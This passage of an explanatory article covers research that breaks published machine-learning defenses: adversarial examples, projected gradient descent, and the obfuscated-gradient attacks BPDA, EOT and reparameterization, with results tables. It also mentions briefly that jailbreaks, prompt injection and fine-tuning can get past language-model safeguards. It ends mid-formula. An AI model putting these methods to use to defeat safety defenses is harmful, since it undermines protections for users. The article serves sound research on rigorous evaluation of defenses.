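# Attacks that defeat published machine-learning safety techniques, and what they teach

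## What is a breaking paper, and what can one prove?

An attacker can deliberately cause a machine-learning model to make mistakes. A defense is a published method for making a model behave safely or correctly under attack. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2013, at first for programs that label images and later for chatbots and other language models. A breaking paper shows by experiment that a defense protects less than its authors claimed. Researchers who write breaking papers usually download or rebuild the defended model, design an attack using their knowledge of how the defense works, and report how often the attack succeeds.

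### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The loss measures how wrong the network is on a given picture, and it rises as the probability the network gives the correct label falls. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number, the direction and rate at which the loss would change when that number increases. In training, engineers compute the gradient for the weights and adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss.

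An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels shows how to change each one to raise the loss. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Changes too faint to notice made a leading network label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The paper named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does much less harm. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it got none right after far fainter adversarial changes. Theorists are still working on why this happens, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to explain it.

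An adversarial example for a picture *x* is a second picture *x′* that is close to *x* and that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers measure closeness by the number of pixels that differ (the L0 distance), the straight-line distance (L2), or the largest change to any single value (L∞). A common L∞ bound is 8/255. Digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A person would normally see the same picture. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may make any change within that bound.

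Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why very small changes to an input are enough to fool a model. If a model only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can shift every value slightly in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then grows by the size of the shift, times the average size of a weight, times the number of values. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8/255 in each raises the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

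### Projected gradient descent

The same explanation gave them a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The usual test today is a patient version of this, projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the original picture, computes the gradient, and moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If a pixel has strayed past the bound, the attacker pulls it back to the bound. Then the attacker repeats the whole step, often hundreds or thousands of times. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, for an L∞ bound:

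$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here *x_i* is the picture after *i* steps, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss, ∇ is the gradient and α is the step size. *B* is the set of pictures within the bound, and Proj pulls the picture back into *B*.

Projected gradient descent finds a damaging picture but isn't guaranteed to find the most damaging one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They also granted that some isolated, much worse picture could exist, and wrote that one can "never be certain" that an attack has found the worst case. They used the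 same method to build a defense, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it as it learns.

### The vocabulary for language models

A language model is also a neural network, and it produces text piece by piece. Its weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, change with every word. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else with the weights can use it to undo that training. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, points out that a developer cannot recall the weights afterwards and that users can get around the models' built-in safeguards.

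Two kinds of attack need only text. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. The attacker may write almost anything, so there is usually no counterpart to the 8/255 bound, and researchers mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behavior. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that success rates for prompt injection fell over time, but that skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. It also puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so attacks that require the weights now apply to quite capable systems.

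### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

Calling a defense "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can test the claim fairly. The threat model has to limit the attacker, who could otherwise corrupt the weights directly or replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A usable threat model for an image classifier might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may change each color value by at most 8/255. The paper concedes that real attackers rarely respect such a bound, but defends using one because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions.

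Researchers distinguish white-box access, where the attacker sees the model's weights and internals, from black-box access, where the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the real target. The US standards agency NIST now uses these terms in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks on both classifiers and generative models by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

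Cryptographers have long held that a defender should assume the attacker knows everything about a system except its key, which the defender can replace much faster than the whole design. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. One of them, as Petitcolas (2023) translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy must be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

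Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow the defender a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that estimate to recover the vector.

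A serious test is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed after the defense is fully specified and using knowledge of how it works. Running existing attacks on a new defense is a much weaker test, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses and they may fail for some incidental reason that an attentive attacker could fix in an afternoon.

### What one successful attack refutes

A robustness claim is a claim that no attack within a given threat model can push robust accuracy below a given level. It covers all attacks, including those nobody has thought of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry because the attacker needs only one successful attack, while the defender must show that none exists. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are.

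*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that an attack sets an upper bound on robustness, and only a proof can set a lower one. Suppose a defense is reported to have 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a breaking paper presents an attack that reduces this to 20%. The true figure is then at most 20%, so the 60% claim is false. The attack would not refute a claim of 15%, though a better one might.

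Random testing cannot show that a system is secure against attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. A mathematical proof can, in principle, show that a system is secure. In 2019, however, they judged that the available proofs covered only the specific images they had been run on and mostly required networks built for the purpose. They also found that the robustness these proofs guaranteed was often orders of magnitude smaller than what the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

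A break therefore refutes only a claim about one defense, under one threat model, at one level of protection. If the designers of a defense claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack must stay within that limit to refute the claim. An attack that succeeds under another measure of distance may show that the defense has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim. A break also does not rule out the general idea behind a defense. Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of the techniques they defeated might still improve robustness. Anyone who claims that one does has to demonstrate it against a strong adaptive attack.

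### The breaks of 2016 and 2017

Defensive distillation was the first prominent case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. A classifier's last step turns raw scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a large number, called the temperature, makes those probabilities less extreme. They trained a network at a high temperature, recorded the probabilities it gave for every training picture, and trained a second network of the same shape on those probabilities at the same temperature. They then set the temperature back to 1 for use. They reported that the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They attributed the drop to distillation shrinking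 the gradients an attacker needs, by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and showed that the old attack had failed because of the size of the network's raw scores. A network trained at temperature 100 compensates by making these scores about 100 times larger. The absolute values of its ten scores added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 in an ordinary network. At temperature 1, scores that large drive the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attack had too little gradient to find them. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before computing the gradient, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of the digits while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86%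 of the time against an ordinary network. They admit that this comparison is a little unfair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method. But in August Carlini and Wagner presented three stronger attacks, one for each measure of distance, and all three succeeded on every distilled network they tried. They also confirmed that the fast gradient sign method failed, even after they rescaled the scores, and said they could not explain why. Distillation did raise the average L2 change an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 color values is only about three steps out of 255 for each.

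By then many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six were much weaker than believed even when the attacker did not know that a detector existed. When the attacker had full knowledge, all ten failed to stop the attack, though some made it harder.

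One typical detector was a network retrained with an extra label for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who targeted the retrained network succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against an undefended network. Another detector flagged images whose internal representations were unlike those of the training data. On CIFAR-10, it was useless even against attacks that didn't target it, because it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

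The most resistant method ran each picture through the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged it if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of their examples. If they had stopped there, the result would have looked like good evidence for the defense. But they found that their loss function guided the search poorly, replaced it with one averaged over many random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the pictures had to be about five times larger than without the defense, though they were still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten methods that was "not completely broken". Seven of the ten had no released code, so the results for those seven come from attacks on Carlini and Wagner's own reconstructions.

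Defenders gradually adopted adaptive testing. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of new defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Defenses kept failing anyway. Athalye and colleagues fully or partly circumvented seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference. Tramèr's group circumvented thirteen more, most of which had come with their own adaptive tests, and twelve defenses for language models later failed under stronger testing.

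## How did the 2018 attacks expose obfuscated gradients?

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses against projected gradient descent or a similar step-by-step attack, and several defenses seemed to withstand it. To learn why, Athalye and colleagues studied the defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They found that most of them worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient. As with defensive distillation, the adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker who repaired the gradient could find them.

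"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used the term obfuscated gradients for cases where a defense's design makes the gradient missing, wrong, random or unusable. Researchers already used the broader term gradient masking, which also covers networks that happen to develop misleading gradients during training.

### Nine defenses from one conference

ICLR accepted thirteen papers on defenses in 2018. Nine of them claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof, and Athalye and colleagues tested all nine. If a defense used random numbers, the attacker knew how it generated them but not which ones would come up. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partially, all within the threat models that the designers had chosen.

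In a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues estimated that evaluation filled about half of most of the defense papers. But the designers mostly ran attacks that were not aimed at their particular defense. The speakers said an evaluation should be a failed attempt to prove the defense wrong. They said they had checked their own work by reproducing the designers' figures with the designers' weaker attacks, showing the designers the new results, and publishing their code. They acknowledged that they might still have made a mistake, and they had made one in one case.

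### Where a gradient can go wrong

On the forward pass, the computer runs a picture through the network's steps to get a label. On the backward pass, it works from the loss back to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. A single step with a useless slope can therefore spoil the whole gradient.

A gradient is *shattered* when some step has no slope or a wrong one. Rounding causes this, and numerical errors can too. A gradient is *stochastic* when the defense randomly alters the picture or the network for every query, so the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. *Vanishing* and *exploding* gradients are so small or so large that they are of little use to an attacker. They come from very long chains of steps, such as a defense that runs the picture through a network repeatedly before classifying it. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.9, their product is about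 0.00003, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is nearly 14,000.

### Shattered gradients: Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Suppose a classifier takes a single number *x* and computes the score 3*g*(*x*) − 2, where *g* rounds *x* to the nearest tenth. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". At *x* = 0.68, *g* gives 0.7 and the score is 0.1, so the label is "cat". Moving *x* to 0.67 or 0.69 doesn't change the score, because both round to 0.7. The slope is zero here and almost everywhere else, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

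Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth function that resembles it. Rounding barely changes *x*, so the attacker can treat *g*(*x*) as *x*, which has slope 1. The slope of the score is then 3, so lowering *x* should lower the score. The attacker moves *x* from 0.68 to 0.64. The real classifier rounds this to 0.6 and computes a score of −0.2, which flips the label to "dog".

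For a classifier *f* behind a preprocessing step *g* that changes its input only slightly, the approximation at a picture *x̂* is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the picture through *g*, computes the ordinary gradient of *f* at the result, and applies it to the original picture. Passing a gradient through a step as if the step were not there was already a training trick, known as the straight-through estimator. BPDA extends it to steps that do not resemble the identity, provided the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates them. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many small updates to the picture.

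The forward pass has to use the real classifier, including its rounding. If the attacker in the example had dropped the rounding on both passes, *x* = 0.66 would have appeared to score −0.02 and the attack would have stopped there, even though the real classifier rounds 0.66 to 0.7 and still outputs "cat". Athalye and colleagues saw the same problem on real defenses, where using the approximation on both passes made an attack many times weaker or useless.

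### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is a defense whose reported robustness fell sharply under the 2018 attacks. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) started from co-author Goodfellow's explanation of adversarial examples, that networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. They tried to break this behavior by replacing each color value with a row of ones and zeros, in which the ones fill up from the left like mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged.

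The encoding jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so ordinary gradient descent does not work on it. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack for encoded inputs and used it to test their networks and to train them adversarially. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack, up from the previous best of 50.00%.

One of the thermometer paper's own tests should have raised suspicion. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, even though the attacker had no access to its weights. An attacker with full access should do at least as well, but the paper's white-box attack reduced accuracy only to about 80%.

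Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding on the forward pass and replaced each jump on the backward pass with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. Against a thermometer network without adversarial training, the designers' attack had left 50% accuracy at a bound of 0.031 (8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). The new attack left 0% at that bound and 1% at half of it. Against the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure with the old attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own (an earlier draft gave 20%). Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47% at the same bound, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which did not teach the network to resist a strong one.

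### Two more shattered defenses

Another group of designers proposed to clean each picture before classifying it. They tried five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colors, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best transformations kept accuracy above 60% under the designers' strongest attack. BPDA with the identity on the backward pass defeated four of the five. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this works so well on JPEG compression because the compression barely changes the picture, even though its rounding destroys the gradient. Cropping needed the treatment for random defenses, described below. The strongest of the five defenses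 fell to 0% accuracy under the smallest changes the designers had considered. The designers told Athalye and colleagues that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

The other case of shattered gradients was a detector, which its designers had not meant as a defense. It measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's internal representation sits among those of its nearest neighbors and tends to be larger for adversarial examples. The designers tried an attack that also pushed this measure down, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that it failed because the gradient accounts only for a picture's current neighbors, which change as the picture changes. They left this gradient unrepaired, ignored the detector, and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector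 passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary test pictures.

### Random defenses: Expectation over Transformation

If a defense picks a random transformation *t* for every picture, an attack tuned to one choice may fail on the next. The attacker needs a picture that fools the classifier on average over all choices. The method for finding one predates the study. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT) for physical objects, which a camera may see from any side, and used it to fabricate three-dimensional objects that fool classifiers across a wide range of viewpoints. A random defense is the same problem with the defender doing the turning. EOT relies on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

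$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here *T* is the distribution from which the defense draws its transformations, 𝔼 is the average over *T*, and *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are *k* transformations the attacker draws from *T*. At each step the attacker computes *k* gradients and follows their average.

One of the ICLR defenses resized each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. The designers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". But an attacker does not need to try every combination, because a fresh random sample at each step estimates the average over all of them well enough. This method,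 EOT, reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. They also argued that a threat model should not limit the attacker's computing power, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The mistake concerned stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero and is more likely to keep the large ones. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random draws and reported that their attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%. Two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written jointly by the defense's lead designer and one of its attackers, showed that the attack had targeted a weakened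 copy. The real defense averages its answer over many random passes. Carlini had left out this averaging when he rebuilt it, so he had to double the number of activations sampled in each layer to keep normal accuracy, which made the pruning much milder.

The original attack failed against the correct version, producing the attacker's chosen wrong label less than half the time even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples made on the unpruned network, and 70% of them worked. This suggested that the unpruned network had more useful gradients. They applied BPDA again, with the real defense on the forward pass and the unpruned network on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The defense was as weak as the 2018 paper had said, but the published evidence for this had been wrong for two years. They found the error only because both sides had released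 their code. They also warned against using BPDA for every bad gradient, since a careless approximation makes an attack worse in many cases.

Defenders responded to EOT with more randomness. A 2019 defense, the Barrage of Random Transforms, draws on 25 transformations in ten groups and applies several of them in random order, which allows a very large number of combinations. It withstood EOT with 10 and with 40 samples per step, and Mucsányi and colleagues still ranked it among the best defenses in 2023. These results are limited evidence of robustness, because 40 samples may give a poor estimate of such a varied average, and an attacker with more samples or a better approximation might succeed.

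### Vanishing and exploding gradients: reparameterization

Two defenses tried to make suspicious pictures more like normal ones using a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. PixelDefend changes the picture step by step into a more probable one nearby and then classifies the result. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient would have to pass back through every step of the repair. Athalye and colleagues avoided those steps by using BPDA with the identity in place of the repair, since the repaired picture looks much like the original, and accuracy fell to 9%.

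Defense-GAN goes further and replaces the entire image. Its generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z* into an image. The defense searches for the *z* whose image *G*(*z*) is closest to the input, then gives the classifier only that image. The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and sending a gradient back through all of them makes it unusable.

Reparameterization gets around such a search by changing what the attacker adjusts. If *g* is the defense's cleaning step, the attacker looks for a smooth function *h* whose outputs *g* leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*. The attacker writes the picture as *x* = *h*(*z*) and adjusts *z*. The cleaning step then drops out of the calculation, and the gradient only has to pass through *f*(*h*(*z*)). For Defense-GAN, the natural choice for *h* is the generator itself, and the attacker solves

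$$\min_z\ \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original picture *x*. The second is small when the classifier gets the image wrong, and *c* sets the balance between them. On MNIST the attack always succeeded, with changes about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, and a perfect search would pass them to the classifier unchanged.

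In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect. Given one of these images, it tends to settle on a slightly different one, which the classifier often labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy on simple handwritten digits. In their talk, they listed Defense-GAN as an open challenge to other attackers.

### The results

| Defense | Pictures | Bound | Accuracy under attack | Gradient problem |
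|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding* | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | Shattered |
| Input transformations* | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% | Shattered |
| Random resizing and padding* | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | Stochastic |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% (corrected in 2020 to 0.1%) | Stochastic |
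| PixelDefend* | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% | Vanishing |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% | Vanishing |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% | None |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% | None |

The L2 bounds are distances that the study adjusts for image size. The rows are not a ranking, because the data sets differ greatly in difficulty. On ImageNet, the attackers also made the task harder by counting only attacks that produced a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

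The four starred defenses were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table gives their results without it. Athalye and colleagues tested only some of the combinations. They found that adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no benefit and adding thermometer encoding made the results worse, but they reported less about the other two.

### Why adversarial training survived

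Mądry and colleagues did not add anything to the network that could disturb a gradient. They changed what the network learns from. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each training picture, not just on the picture itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* is a training picture, *y* is its correct label, δ is a change to the picture and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximum, and the defender the outer minimum. If the defender could make the inner maximum small for every picture, no allowed change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

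Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of pictures, they ran seven attack steps, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures. By Danskin's theorem, this adjustment lowers the worst-case loss under certain conditions. Those conditions do not quite hold for neural networks, and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, but the loss under attack fell steadily in their experiments.

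The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method at the full allowed perturbation size, it learned to recognize only that attack's narrow range of changes and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier must correctly label each picture and all slightly altered versions of it, which takes a more complicated boundary than labeling the original pictures alone.

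Their large network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. At the 8/255 bound, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. It was 64.2% on examples made using a separately trained copy. Attacks worked better with more steps and with access to the network itself, as they should when the gradients are sound. Attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 47%, so the network got more than half of the pictures wrong, but this was in line with what its designers had reported. Later forms of adversarial training have raised accuracy under attack.

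The method has clear drawbacks. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that training with *T* attack steps takes at least *T* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so at least eight times as much here. Athalye and colleagues add that researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ changes gives limited protection against other kinds of change. Cascade adversarial training, the other defense that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept little accuracy under attack, even at half the usual bound.

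### Five warning signs, and their limits

Athalye and colleagues used these cases to list signs that a defense is masking its gradients. Each sign is a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attacks are working properly.

- **One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.** An attacker who can take many steps should do at least as well as one who takes a single step, so the longer attack has probably become stuck.
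- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.
- **Attacks with no limit on the change fall short of 100%.** Such an attacker could replace the picture with a different one.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** The study suggests trying 100,000 or more random changes within the bound.
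- **Raising the bound does not raise the success rate.** A larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does.

The papers proposing several of the broken defenses had already reported such results. The thermometer network did worse against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. The Defense-GAN paper reported that an attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeded less than 5% of the time against its strongest model. The second sign also helped Dhillon and Carlini in 2020.

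Every gradient-masking defense that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of the signs, but they cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers soon began to use the list as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise to a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had checked it for all five signs and found none.

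Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet categories. Under ten steps of projected gradient descent with a bound of 4/255, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. They repeated this with other ways of adding the noise, a smaller bound and a second type of network, and the noisy network did worse than its plain counterpart in all sixteen comparisons. A few of the noisy networks kept some advantage against the one-step attack, which is the weaker test. Popovic and colleagues rely on the defense's original paper for the claim that it passes the checklist, and did not rerun all five checks on their own networks.

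They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist for random defenses, and they expect that some masking would go undetected even then. A warning sign from the list is good evidence that an evaluation has gone wrong, but finding none shows only that those five symptoms are absent. Attackers also have to do more than repair gradients, since no single strategy would have been enough for the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

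Researchers still miss signs that an evaluation is flawed. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examined a defense that a leading security conference had just accepted. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Carlini wrote that the defense paper's own figures already contained all the evidence needed to see that the evaluation was wrong.

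## How are strong attacks found, and can the search be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses using techniques that were already known. Most of the defenses' designers had run adaptive attacks of their own, but had not run them well. They often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out what needed to change. Tramèr's team suspected that earlier papers on breaking defenses had contributed to this, because they usually presented only the final, successful attack, and not how the attackers had found it or what they had tried first. The team therefore wrote up the whole search for each defense, including failed attempts.

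### How Tramèr's team worked

The team chose defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. If two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team picked only one. It reported on every defense it initially selected, so it did not reach thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out defenses it couldn't break. But because the thirteen are not a random sample, they don't give a failure rate for all the defenses of the time.

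For each defense, the researchers read the paper and the code and looked for reasons the designers' attacks might have missed adversarial examples. They tested these hypotheses with the simplest attack they could, usually projected gradient descent with a suitable loss, and made it more complex only when it failed. When a simple attack fails, the attacker can usually find out why. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

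One of the thirteen was a detector with two checks. It rejected a picture if random noise changed the classifier's output too much, or if turning the picture into an adversarial example took too many steps. The designers had attacked it with a loss that summed four terms, which is hard to optimize because progress on one term can undo progress on another. Tramèr's team first made an ordinary adversarial example that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between that picture and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

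A complicated defense may also depend on a single part. One classifier ran three networks and combined four scores for each possible label. Researchers attacking it found that only one score differed much between labels. They targeted that score alone, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Another defense compressed each picture before classifying it. Its designers had tested it only with adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. Tramèr's team attacked the compression and the classifier together, and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for a classifier with no defense.

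### Consistent loss functions

A gradient attack tries to make a classifier give a wrong answer by increasing a loss, which is a proxy for that goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, the attacker may find images with a high loss and still not fool the classifier. Obfuscated gradients are a separate problem, because they prevent the attacker from finding high-loss images.

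The team met this problem in a defense that they had expected to survive. It used one detector network for each label, adversarially trained to give altered pictures of other things a low score. The classifier chose the label whose detector gave the highest score, and rejected the picture if even that score was too low. For a picture *x′* with correct label *y*, the designers' attack maximized

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

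where *h_i* is the score from the detector for label *i*. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so the loss is 2. A change that adds 4 to both scores raises the loss to 6, but the label is still "cat". Another change might give 3 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". This fools the classifier, yet the loss is only 4, so an attacker who maximizes the loss would choose the change that fails.

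Tramèr's team instead picked a wrong label *t* and maximized

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

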